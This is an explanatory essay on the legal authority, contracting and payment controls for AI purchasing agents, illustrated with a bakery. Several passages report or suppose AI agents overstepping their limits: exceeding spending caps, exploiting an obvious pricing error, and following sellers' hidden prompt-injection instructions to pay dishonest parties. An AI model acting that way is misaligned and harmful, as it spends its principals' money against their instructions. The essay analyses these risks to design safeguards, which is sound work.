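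AI agents that use a web browser depend less on the seller's cooperation. They can log in and click the same buttons as a person, so the seller does not have to build an API for them or even know that they are there. But if an agent runs on the owner's computer while she is logged in to her bank, it might also be able to raise its own spending cap through the browser as easily as it places an order.

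Desai and Riedl are therefore right about limits that a program can check, such as an amount or a name on a list, as long as every commitment has to go through the check and the agent cannot change the check.

South and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the firm limits apply to the resources an agent can use, such as accounts, folders and websites. Tasks are harder to define, but an agent without access to the payroll system cannot change anyone's salary, even if it misunderstands its task. Since few people can write machine-readable rules, South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate ordinary language into rules for the user to correct and approve. If the bakery's owner wrote "our usual mills", the model might list three accounts, and she could see that one belonged to a mill she stopped using in the spring. Her review matters because the researchers leave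 the question of how reliably models translate such rules to later work.

### Authenticated delegation

The bakery's payment system can stop an order, but it gives a supplier no evidence that an order is genuine. South and colleagues propose a way for the supplier to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, on whose behalf the agent is acting, and what the agent may do. Their design extends two protocols that are already in wide use. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another with the user's permission, as when a calendar application reads her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. For the bakery, the process would run as follows:

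1. **User identity.** The owner signs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for people's accounts. It issues a signed ID token, a small data file that identifies her.
2. **Agent identity.** She registers the AI agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token with a unique identifier, which can also describe what the software can and cannot do.
3. **Delegation credential.** She creates a delegation token that authorises this agent to act for her. It refers to both ID tokens, for example through a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody can use it for a different agent.
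4. **Scope.** The token lists the agent's limits, such as ingredients only and at most $5,000 an order. It also carries an expiry date or an address where others can check whether she has cancelled it.
5. **Signature.** She signs the token with a secret cryptographic key. If anyone changes $5,000 to $50,000, the signature no longer matches.
6. **Check by the counterparty.** The supplier's software receives the tokens with the order. It verifies the signatures, checks that the tokens belong together and compares the order with the limits before accepting it.

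The description of the agent in the second step can matter as much as the limits on its authority. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can only process text, but the portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a patient file that includes a video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had disclosed that the agent could only process text, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video. South and colleagues also want two agents dealing with each other to identify themselves. Otherwise someone could pose as a hospital and send an insurer's agent false claims, or pose as a miller and collect the bakery's money.

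A delegation token would also have legal consequences, because it is a statement from the principal to the counterparty. A token with a $5,000 limit would give the supplier notice of that limit and make it hard for the bakery to disown a $4,800 order by pointing to a lower limit it had kept private.

Some of the bakery's limits do not fit well in a token. The miller cannot see what the agent has ordered from other suppliers, so if the agent has already spent $18,000 this month and orders another $4,000 of flour, every signature will still be valid. The bakery must keep that total itself or let suppliers ask it to confirm each order. A token with the full supplier list would show each supplier who its competitors are, and a seller who learns that the agent can spend $5,000 on an order might quote $4,900. Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), can let the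 agent reveal only the parts of a credential that a transaction needs, but the bakery may then be unable to rely on the limits it has hidden. South and colleagues also note that the standard has less ready-made software than OpenID Connect.

A valid signature also does not prove that the signer had authority to bind the bakery. A shop assistant with a company login could register an AI agent and sign a token for it, and the login is no better proof of authority than the e-mail address was in the *CSX* case. The supplier needs separate evidence that the signer may buy for the bakery, such as a letter from the owner when the two businesses first deal with each other.

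Standards bodies have since begun working on this problem. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025, with Tobin South as lead editor. It found that existing protocols work reasonably well for agents within a single organisation but need further work for agents that cross between organisations or delegate to one another. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. Other groups are developing signed payment mandates for individual purchases.

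### When one agent delegates to another

A human agent ordinarily needs the principal's permission to appoint a subagent, because the principal chose that agent in particular. The bakery's grant likewise forbids the AI agent to delegate its authority. Read literally, this ban could stop the software from working at all, because many AI agents divide their tasks among other agents. Desai and Riedl mention Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an "Orchestrator" directs separate agents that browse the web, handle files and write code.

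The grant should therefore define what it forbids. Helper programs within the same product do little harm if they use the bakery's existing credentials and count towards the same caps. An agent run by another company is different, because the bakery has not chosen that company and may have no contract with it. For example, the bakery's agent could ask a freight company's agent for a quote but not let that agent book lorries on the bakery's account.

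If the bakery did allow delegation to outside agents, each new credential could be no broader than the one it came from. If the purchasing agent authorised a specialist agent to buy $2,000 of fruit a month, that $2,000 would have to come out of the original $20,000. If the purchasing agent could instead copy its own cap to ten other agents, they could spend $200,000 between them.

The supplier must also be able to trace the fruit order back to the bakery through each agent that handled it. In 2020, the Internet Engineering Task Force published an OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, which provides a way to record this chain. A token can name the agent now acting and, nested inside that entry, the agents that acted before it. But under the standard, services must ignore the earlier agents when they decide whether to grant access. A supplier could see that the purchasing agent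 had passed its authority on, but the record would not prove that it had been allowed to. To verify that, the supplier would need a signed credential for each step and would have to compare each one with the one before it.

### Whether the counterparty must accept

Even a perfect credential does not oblige a supplier to deal with the agent. Banks used to frustrate families by refusing valid powers of attorney or insisting on their own forms. Under one of the two versions of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act that states can adopt, anyone who receives a notarised power has seven business days to accept it or ask for more evidence, such as a lawyer's opinion. If they wrongly refuse, a court can order them to accept the power and pay the legal costs. In return, the Act protects anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith, even if the signature turns out to be forged or the power had already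 ended.

The duty has exceptions. A bank can refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid. Nobody has to accept a power for a transaction they could have refused to make with the principal. So a bank must release a father's savings to his daughter if it would have to release them to him, but a shop that is free to turn him away can also turn her away.

The Act gives AI agents no such help. The dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows what can happen when a business has no duty to accept an agent's authority. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes Perplexity's Comet as a browser that logs in to users' Amazon accounts, views products and starts purchases for them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human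 user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

Comet had its users' permission to access their accounts but lacked Amazon's permission to access its site. In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, relying on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not keep using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even with users' permission.

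The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court found Amazon unlikely to succeed because users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges described Comet's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

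The ruling does not establish that a website must accept an AI agent. The court limited it to what "access" means in the hacking statutes, on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as in tort. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The court's use of the tool view helps Perplexity but puts its users at risk, because if they are the ones visiting the site, they may also be the ones breaking its terms. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against those users. He also suggests that a software provider that does more to help its users act might cross an undefined line and become the responsible party.

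Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September 2026, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use the details without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

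Authenticated delegation could meet the objections about identity and passwords, because the agent would identify itself and use its own credential instead of the customer's password. It would not address Amazon's commercial objection. Whether the law should override that objection depends partly on how much the customer needs an agent. A father who has lost his mental capacity cannot go to the bank himself, whereas most Amazon customers can do their own shopping. But South and colleagues note that some people use AI agents because they cannot deal with websites directly, which puts them closer to the father's position. A legislature could adapt the Uniform Act's bargain for these people. Large websites would have to accept agents that identify themselves and carry a valid credential, but the law would protect websites that rely on the credential in good faith and let them refuse for genuine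 security reasons.

Without such a law, the bakery should assume that any supplier can turn its agent away, and that the bakery may be in breach if the agent ignores a supplier's terms. It should add a supplier to the approved list only after checking that the supplier's terms allow AI agents, or after getting the supplier's written consent. The grant should also require the agent to identify itself as the bakery's software whenever it places an order.

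## Signing contracts

A miller that takes orders from the bakery's AI agent needs to know that each order creates a contract. The bakery's owner may not have read the terms, and if the miller uses software too, it may be that no human knows of the order until the flour arrives. Contract law ordinarily requires the parties to agree, and software cannot be a party. Legislators dealt with a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s, when manufacturers' computers were sending orders to suppliers' computers. They treated the people and companies using the software as the parties, and did not let them escape a contract merely because no human had reviewed it. These rules work well for routine orders but are less helpful when the software exceeds its instructions.

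### The American statutes

The main American rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted as a model for the states. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. The bakery's software fits this definition. The name is misleading, because the drafters' official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool, not a legal agent.

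Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. *Automated transaction*, in the West Virginia Code, repeats this wording exactly. A human can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that she knows will complete a purchase. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so the bakery's owner supplies hers when she sets the agent to buy flour. Chopra and White found it awkward to say that a principal had agreed to terms she had never seen, but section 14 doesn't require proof that she saw them.

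Under Section 9's attribution rule, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the commissioners count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. In one of their examples, a computer sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock reaches a set level, and both the order and the signature are the owner's. American sales law ordinarily requires a signed record for goods priced at $500 or more, and the bakery's name at the foot of the agent's e-mail can serve as the signature. If the bakery claims that an impostor sent the e-mail, the miller can use the agent's cryptographic credentials as evidence that the agent sent it.

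The Act also treats a message as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual knows it is there. If only the bakery's software opened a miller's revised quote, the bakery still cannot claim that the quote never arrived.

Section 10 protects humans who make mistakes when dealing with machines. Suppose a café owner types 1,000 loaves instead of 100 into the bakery's automated order page. She can undo the order if the page gave her no chance to catch the error, as long as she tells the bakery promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the bread, and has not benefited from it. The bakery could prevent most such claims by adding a confirmation screen.

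The section does not give the software's user the same protection. If the bakery's agent orders 1,000 sacks of flour instead of 100, the comments class this as a system error. The bakery must then rely on any error-checking procedure it had agreed on with the miller, or on the general law of mistake, which sometimes releases a party who was wrong about something basic to the deal.

Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not specify when an action is attributable, and Baker McKenzie notes that this leaves room for the courts to decide. States that enact the uniform Act can substitute its rules for the federal rule, so the federal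 condition matters most where a state has not done so.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, call it well settled that AI agents can form contracts for their users, but add that agency law may also apply. Agency law is most likely to matter when an agent exceeds its limits. The commissioners' example concerned a computer ordering goods within set parameters, which a fixed program does unless it has a bug. An AI agent can accept a $6,200 order even when its instructions set a $5,000 cap, and neither statute has a specific rule for that situation.

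### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt. It completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The Model Law, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output their users cannot fully predict.

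Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing their systems' actions. If they have none, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide recommends looking for whoever has the strongest link to the action, based on facts such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the bakery rents its AI agent from a software vendor, the vendor may operate the system, but the bakery uses it to buy flour, so the order is the bakery's. The bakery can still bring any claim it has against the vendor.

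This is clearer than the phrase "legally attributable", but it covers only attribution. UNCITRAL leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law, including the law of agency. Even if the $6,200 order is attributed to the bakery and not to its vendor, whether the bakery must pay depends on that other law.

Article 8, which countries can choose to adopt, prevents a counterparty from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how a man persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new Chevrolet. The dealer could not reasonably have expected such a sale, and the buyer must have known that, so article 8 would stop him from enforcing the sale.

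No country appears to have enacted the model law yet. UNCITRAL's table of enactments, updated on 1 September, has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026), and the enactments it counted for 2025 concerned transferable records, insolvency and electronic commerce (UNCITRAL, 2026). A 2025 Commonwealth model law on digital trade does cover automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes it as an attempt to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts.

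Meanwhile, businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which proposes legal reforms. The institute had not approved the May draft.

### Two decisions about software

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore courts had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. In 2017, a technical fault cut off Quoine's cryptocurrency platform from outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to use a preset price of ten bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, when it lacked market data. The fault also triggered forced sales from other customers' accounts at the best price on the platform, which was B2C2's. B2C2 gained bitcoin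 worth millions of dollars. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which someone who knows that the other side is badly mistaken about the terms cannot hold them to the contract. It argued that human traders would have realised the price was wrong, but no human at B2C2 saw the price before the trades went through. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the courts regarded the programs as "mere machines" that had done exactly what their programmers told them. The courts therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. He had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake, so Quoine lost, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2020.

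Lord Mance, one of the appeal judges, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The majority's rule is more predictable because it depends on what the programmer knew, not on a judgement made after the trade. But it lets a firm keep a windfall that it would have to give up if a human had accepted the same price. Lord Mance's approach would treat automated and human traders more alike, but it would also open more automated trades to challenge.

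In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger to buy a ticket and apply for a reduced fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow refunds after the purchase. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. It reasoned that the airline had not taken enough care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

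The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement, rather than breach of contract. The decision therefore only indirectly supports enforcing a deal that a chatbot agrees to, but it does make it harder for a company to disown its software. Gilbert + Tobin point out that both defendants wanted the court to treat software as more than a tool, for opposite reasons. Quoine wanted to attribute the program's supposed knowledge to B2C2, while Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for what its program wrote.

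### Software that chooses its own terms

A car park's owner chooses the price its ticket machine charges. An airline may not know what fare its pricing program will quote, but its staff wrote the rule that produces the fare. The same is true of a trading algorithm. Gilbert + Tobin explain that lawyers can therefore say the user intended whatever price the rule produced.

This explanation is less convincing for an AI agent that the bakery tells to "get a good deal on flour". The agent might offer to accept deliveries at 5 a.m. in return for a 6% discount, although nobody at the bakery had thought of this exchange. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. The American commissioners foresaw part of the problem when drafting their rules. They wrote in 1999 that programs might one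 day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly, but they did not explain what should change.

The majority's test in *Quoine* would also be hard to apply. Suppose the miller's clerk offers flour at $4 a sack instead of $40, and the bakery's AI agent accepts at once. The company that trained the model never considered the price of flour, and the bakery's owner was asleep. If only their knowledge counts, the bakery could keep the flour at that price. But the agent might have written in its log that the price looks like a typing error and that it should accept before the miller notices. A court that ignored the note would let the bakery profit from conduct that the law of mistake forbids for a human buyer. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a user's state of mind from the system's design and the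 circumstances of its use, but dropped it and left the matter to judges.

Gilbert + Tobin discuss two ways of adapting the law. Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying agency law to the contracts they make without treating them as persons. Oliver proposes that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. This avoids asking what the program intended, since the user's conduct shows an intention to be bound.

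Taken literally, Oliver's proposal would make the bakery pay for anything its agent agreed to buy, even from a miller that knew about the cap. It would be more reasonable to read the open offer together with any limits the bakery had told the miller about, but the result would be close to apparent authority. An open offer also does not solve the problem of the $4 flour, because a court applying the law of mistake still has to examine someone's knowledge.

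### The $6,200 order

Suppose an approved miller quotes $6,200 for a delivery of flour in October. The AI agent accepts by e-mail despite the $5,000 cap, the bakery's payment system blocks the payment, and the miller demands its money. Whether the bakery must pay depends on which legal rule the court applies, and the outcome under each rule depends on a different fact.

| Rule | Result | Deciding fact |
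|---|---|---|
| Tool view | The order binds the bakery unless it has an excuse such as mistake | The bakery's own software sent the acceptance while doing the job the bakery gave it |
| Actual authority | The agent had none for this order | The $5,000 cap in the grant |
| Apparent authority | The order binds the bakery if the miller reasonably believed that the agent could place it | What the bakery told or showed the miller |
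| Ratification | The order binds the bakery as if it had authorised it from the start | Whether the owner approves the order once she knows its terms |

On the tool view, the bakery is bound by an order that exceeds a cap the miller didn't know about. The miller would have no reason to think that an order for $6,200 of flour at a normal price was a mistake, unless the bakery had told the miller about the cap.

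The written cap also determines the agent's actual authority, because an exact figure leaves no room for implied authority beyond it. But the owner could weaken the cap through her conduct. If she had seen three orders of about $6,000 over the summer and paid them without objection, the miller could argue that she no longer insisted on the limit.

If the owner had introduced the software as the bakery's flour buyer and never mentioned a cap, the miller could rely on apparent authority even if the software lacked actual authority. An order of $6,200 would not surprise a bakery supplier. A signed token with a $5,000 limit would probably defeat the miller's argument, even if only the miller's software had read the token.

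If the agent had neither kind of authority, the owner can still ratify the order. She could do this by telling the miller to deliver the flour, or by baking with it once she knows the price. She must accept the whole order, so she cannot approve $5,000 of it and refuse the rest. If a night baker who knows nothing about the order opens two sacks, that alone does not ratify it, although the bakery would probably have to pay for the flour it used.

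Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law would probably not help the bakery, even in a country that had adopted it. The bakery would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected an order above its cap, and that the miller knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study in which AI agents shopping for a mobile phone went well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was in the middle of the price range. A bakery that knew of such results would find the first point hard to prove.

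A clause in the supply agreement would protect the bakery better. It could provide that no order above $5,000 binds the bakery until the owner confirms the order by telephone. The miller would then know to wait for the call before loading the lorry.

### When AI agents bargain with each other

An AI agent can also make a bad bargain without exceeding its authority. If the bakery's agent pays $4,800 for flour that a better negotiator would have bought for $4,300, the bakery must still pay because the order is within the cap. Anthropic designed Project Deal partly to find out whether people with weaker agents would get worse deals.

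In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred style of negotiation. Each had $100 to spend. Anthropic then ran four versions of the market in parallel, but only one determined which goods changed hands. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

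People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two versions. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants mostly did not notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher initial asking prices of the sellers who gave them. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical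 to the one he already owned.

Opus's advantage as a buyer was about 12% of the average price. On the bakery's monthly budget of $20,000, that would be $2,400. The gap might be smaller for flour, which has a market price, unlike an old bicycle. The bakery should check its agent's results against other mills' quotes rather than rely on its impression that the deals seem fair.

Microsoft researchers simulated a larger market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with 100 agents acting for customers and 300 for businesses. The customers' agents looked for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for what they chose. The strongest models came close to the best possible results for customers, but only when the search system found suitable businesses. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a business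 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

The researchers also had some sellers try to manipulate the buyers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but GPT-4o and a small open model, Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to dishonest sellers who hid instructions in their messages. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the law still distinguishes a manipulated choice from a poor one. A buyer cannot cancel a contract because their agent took the first offer, but could argue fraud if the agent followed a seller's hidden instructions. Article 8 would also apply in that case, because the seller would know that the buyer had not expected the purchase.

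### The ClawBank and Shodai contract

In June 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had, for the first time, negotiated, signed and carried out a "Ricardian contract" on their own. A Ricardian contract combines an ordinary legal document with code that computers can interpret and carry out. According to the companies' account, reported in iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026), the agents agreed on the work, price, deadlines and acceptance conditions. They used a standard electronic signature and linked the document to a smart contract, a program that carries out terms automatically, on Shodai's platform. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said the only objective he had given his software was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

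The companies described the agents as formally incorporated, but software that runs a company cannot itself be incorporated. The uniform American Act treats corporations as persons and programs as tools. If the Act applies, any contract is between the companies in whose names the agents signed. Those companies owe the work and the payment, and only they can sue. The signatures do not make the agents legal peers of humans, although Joe Lubin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said the announcement pointed to an economy in which humans and AI agents act as peers.

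Section 14 has allowed for contracts made without a human negotiator since 1999, so the absence of one does not make the contract legally new. The smart contract does not settle every dispute. UNCITRAL's guide explains that code often only carries out a contract whose terms are written elsewhere. If the document promised payment for satisfactory work but the code released the money as soon as a file arrived, a court would still have to decide whether the payment was due.

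It is harder to say whether the companies are bound when their agents are free to choose the terms. An instruction to buy or sell something sets no price limit, list of goods or end date. If one company later refused to perform, it could use Scholz's argument that such a vague instruction does not show an intention to be bound. The other company could reply, as Oliver would, that anyone who gives software such an instruction has agreed to whatever deals it makes.

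## Holding and spending money

When an AI agent buys flour for a bakery, the bakery owes the money, and the agent can pay the miller only if the bakery gives it access to funds. The bakery owns its bank balance, which in law is a debt the bank owes it. A bookkeeper with the online banking login controls the account but owns none of the money. A delivery driver with a fuel card can only start single payments, and the card company refuses any that are not for fuel. An AI agent can be given either kind of access, but it cannot own the money. Hoppe (2026) writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* that AI wallets "can move money without becoming legally responsible for what they do".

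Ownership matters most in a bankruptcy. If the bakery fails, its creditors can take the money in an account that the agent controls, because the money still belongs to the bakery. If the software vendor fails, its creditors cannot take that money, as long as the account is in the bakery's name. If the vendor pools its customers' money in its own account, the bakery faces more risk, because it may have only a claim against an insolvent company.

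### Why an AI agent cannot be a trustee

A trustee must own the trust property, which is one reason McCullagh gives for excluding AI systems from the role, according to Legal Theory Blog. If a grandmother tried to transfer $200,000 to an AI agent for a child's education, the agent could not legally receive it. If her will left the money in trust with the agent as trustee, a court would probably appoint a human or corporate trustee instead, since courts ordinarily do not let a trust fail for lack of a trustee.

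The child would also have nobody to sue if the software wasted the money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* describes an AI agent's "fiduciary duty" as ultimately a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A court cannot enforce those instructions the way it can order a trustee to repay what he lost.

A human trustee can still use an AI agent. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, lets a trustee delegate whatever a prudent trustee of comparable skill could properly delegate. The trustee must take care in choosing the agent, setting the terms and reviewing the work, and is not liable to the beneficiaries for the agent's mistakes if he does so. But the section that grants this protection also requires the agent to owe the trust a duty of reasonable care, which software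 cannot do. A court would therefore have good reason to refuse the trustee this protection and treat the software's mistakes as his own.

Under English law, the Trustee Act 2000 prevents trustees of a private trust from delegating decisions about whether or how to distribute its property. They can delegate investment decisions, but only under a written agreement and a written policy for the agent to follow.

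The grandmother's brother, as trustee, could safely let an AI agent pay the school's termly invoice up to a fixed amount, draft the accounts and compare investments. He should decide for himself whether a year in Spain counts as education. He should also make the final choice of investments, because trustees must invest as a prudent investor would. According to an article on LexBlog, AI has trouble with investing because markets keep changing, financial data are limited and useful signals are hard to separate from noise.

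The terms of a trust can weaken these safeguards. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* warns that Delaware allows a trust to excuse its trustee from liability for anything except "willful misconduct". A brother who never looked at the AI agent's payments might then owe the child nothing. The grandmother should refuse such a clause if she expects him to rely on software.

### The Roman peculium

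Some legal scholars look to ancient Rome for a model of how someone without legal personality can manage money. Roman masters could give an enslaved person a fund, called a *peculium*, to run a business. The master owned both the fund and the person who managed it. The 2025 paper *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* explains that Roman law regarded enslaved people as both human beings with a will and property. They could buy goods for their masters, but under early Roman law nobody could sue them.

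Roman magistrates later let creditors sue the master instead. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how the master's liability depended on his part in the deal. Suppose an enslaved baker managed a fund worth 10,000 sesterces and bought grain on credit for 15,000. If the master had ordered the purchase, the grain merchant could recover all 15,000 from him. If the baker had made the purchase while managing the fund, the merchant could recover at most 10,000, and the master could first deduct anything the baker owed him. The master was also liable for whatever had benefited his household, such as grain used to feed it.

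*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium" for AI agents. This would be registered capital or insurance to cover the damage an agent might cause, similar to an escrow account, in which a third party holds money until certain conditions are met.

The Roman rules show that the law can let someone run a business with a fund they don't own, and can limit the owner's liability to that fund. The bakery's $20,000 monthly cap restricts what the agent can spend, but a supplier with a valid contract can still claim against everything the bakery owns. To limit its liability, the bakery would need a separate company with its own capital, or suppliers who agreed to claim only against a particular fund.

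The peculium is indefensible as a moral precedent. The people who managed these funds were enslaved, and their masters could sell them, beat them and separate them from their families. The arrangement let masters profit from their skill while denying them legal ownership of what they earned. Comparing them to software risks treating them as equipment, or implying that using software wrongs it as slavery wronged them. Neither idea follows from a rule about who is liable for a purchase. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) calls the reliance on slavery law "not the strongest case to be made", since legislatures can create similar structures today without it. Companies and escrow accounts already separate a fund from its owner's other property, and they are better models for a modern statute.

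### A payment mandate, step by step

An escrow account protects money by keeping it separate, whereas a payment mandate restricts how an AI agent can use money that stays in the bakery's account. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for such mandates. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group now developing its payment specifications, and Google and Mastercard supplied the initial designs.

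AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates permission to buy from permission to pay. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. If the bakery's owner wants the agent to buy flour while she is away, the process runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts both mandates. The checkout mandate lists the permitted sellers and goods, and the payment mandate sets limits such as the largest payment, the permitted payees and the dates. They are "open" because they do not yet refer to a particular order.
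2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the owner's banking app, shows her the drafts. It must run on ordinary code, not a language model. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves the mandates, which the app signs. Both contain the AI agent's public key, so other software cannot use them.
3. The agent chooses the flour, and the miller's system sends a signed statement of the goods and the price.
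4. The agent prepares "closed" mandates for this order and signs them with its own secret key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the miller's statement.
5. The credential provider, which stores the bakery's card details, compares the payment with the owner's limits. If the payment passes, it releases a payment token.
6. The miller's system checks that the order matches its own statement and the owner's limits on sellers and goods. It then starts the payment, and the miller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
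7. The miller signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

If the miller's system cannot determine whether the order meets a limit, it can send the order back to the owner for approval. When she is present from the start, she sees the exact goods and price and approves the closed mandates herself.

The two mandates and two receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. If the bakery denies that it authorised the flour purchase, they show what limits the owner approved, what the miller offered and what the agent accepted. According to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a card network could compare these records with the complaint to help decide who was responsible. But the protocol doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long anyone must keep the records. The records can't show whether the agent bought the right kind of flour for the bakery's bread.

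The miller sees the checkout mandate but need not see the payment limits or the names of other suppliers. This prevents a seller from learning the $5,000 cap and quoting $4,900. But the miller may then have no notice of the cap, so the bakery should still state it in its supply agreement.

The current version of AP2 does not fit the bakery's monthly cap neatly. Its *Payment Mandate* includes a limit on each payment and a total budget for repeated payments, but the budget covers the whole life of the mandate and does not reset each month. The owner would have to sign separate $20,000 mandates for October, November and December. She also could not sign one list for a month's flour and let the agent split the order between four deliveries, because AP2's rule for checking lists of goods does not yet support this.

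A programmer could also get the units wrong. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the maximum for a single payment is in cents, but the example budget appears to be in dollars. If the bakery's programmer entered both in cents, the $20,000 budget would become $2 million.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. A dishonest seller might persuade the agent to choose poor-quality flour, but the protocol's signed limits would still restrict how much the agent could pay and to whom. The limits work only if companies check the mandates they receive.

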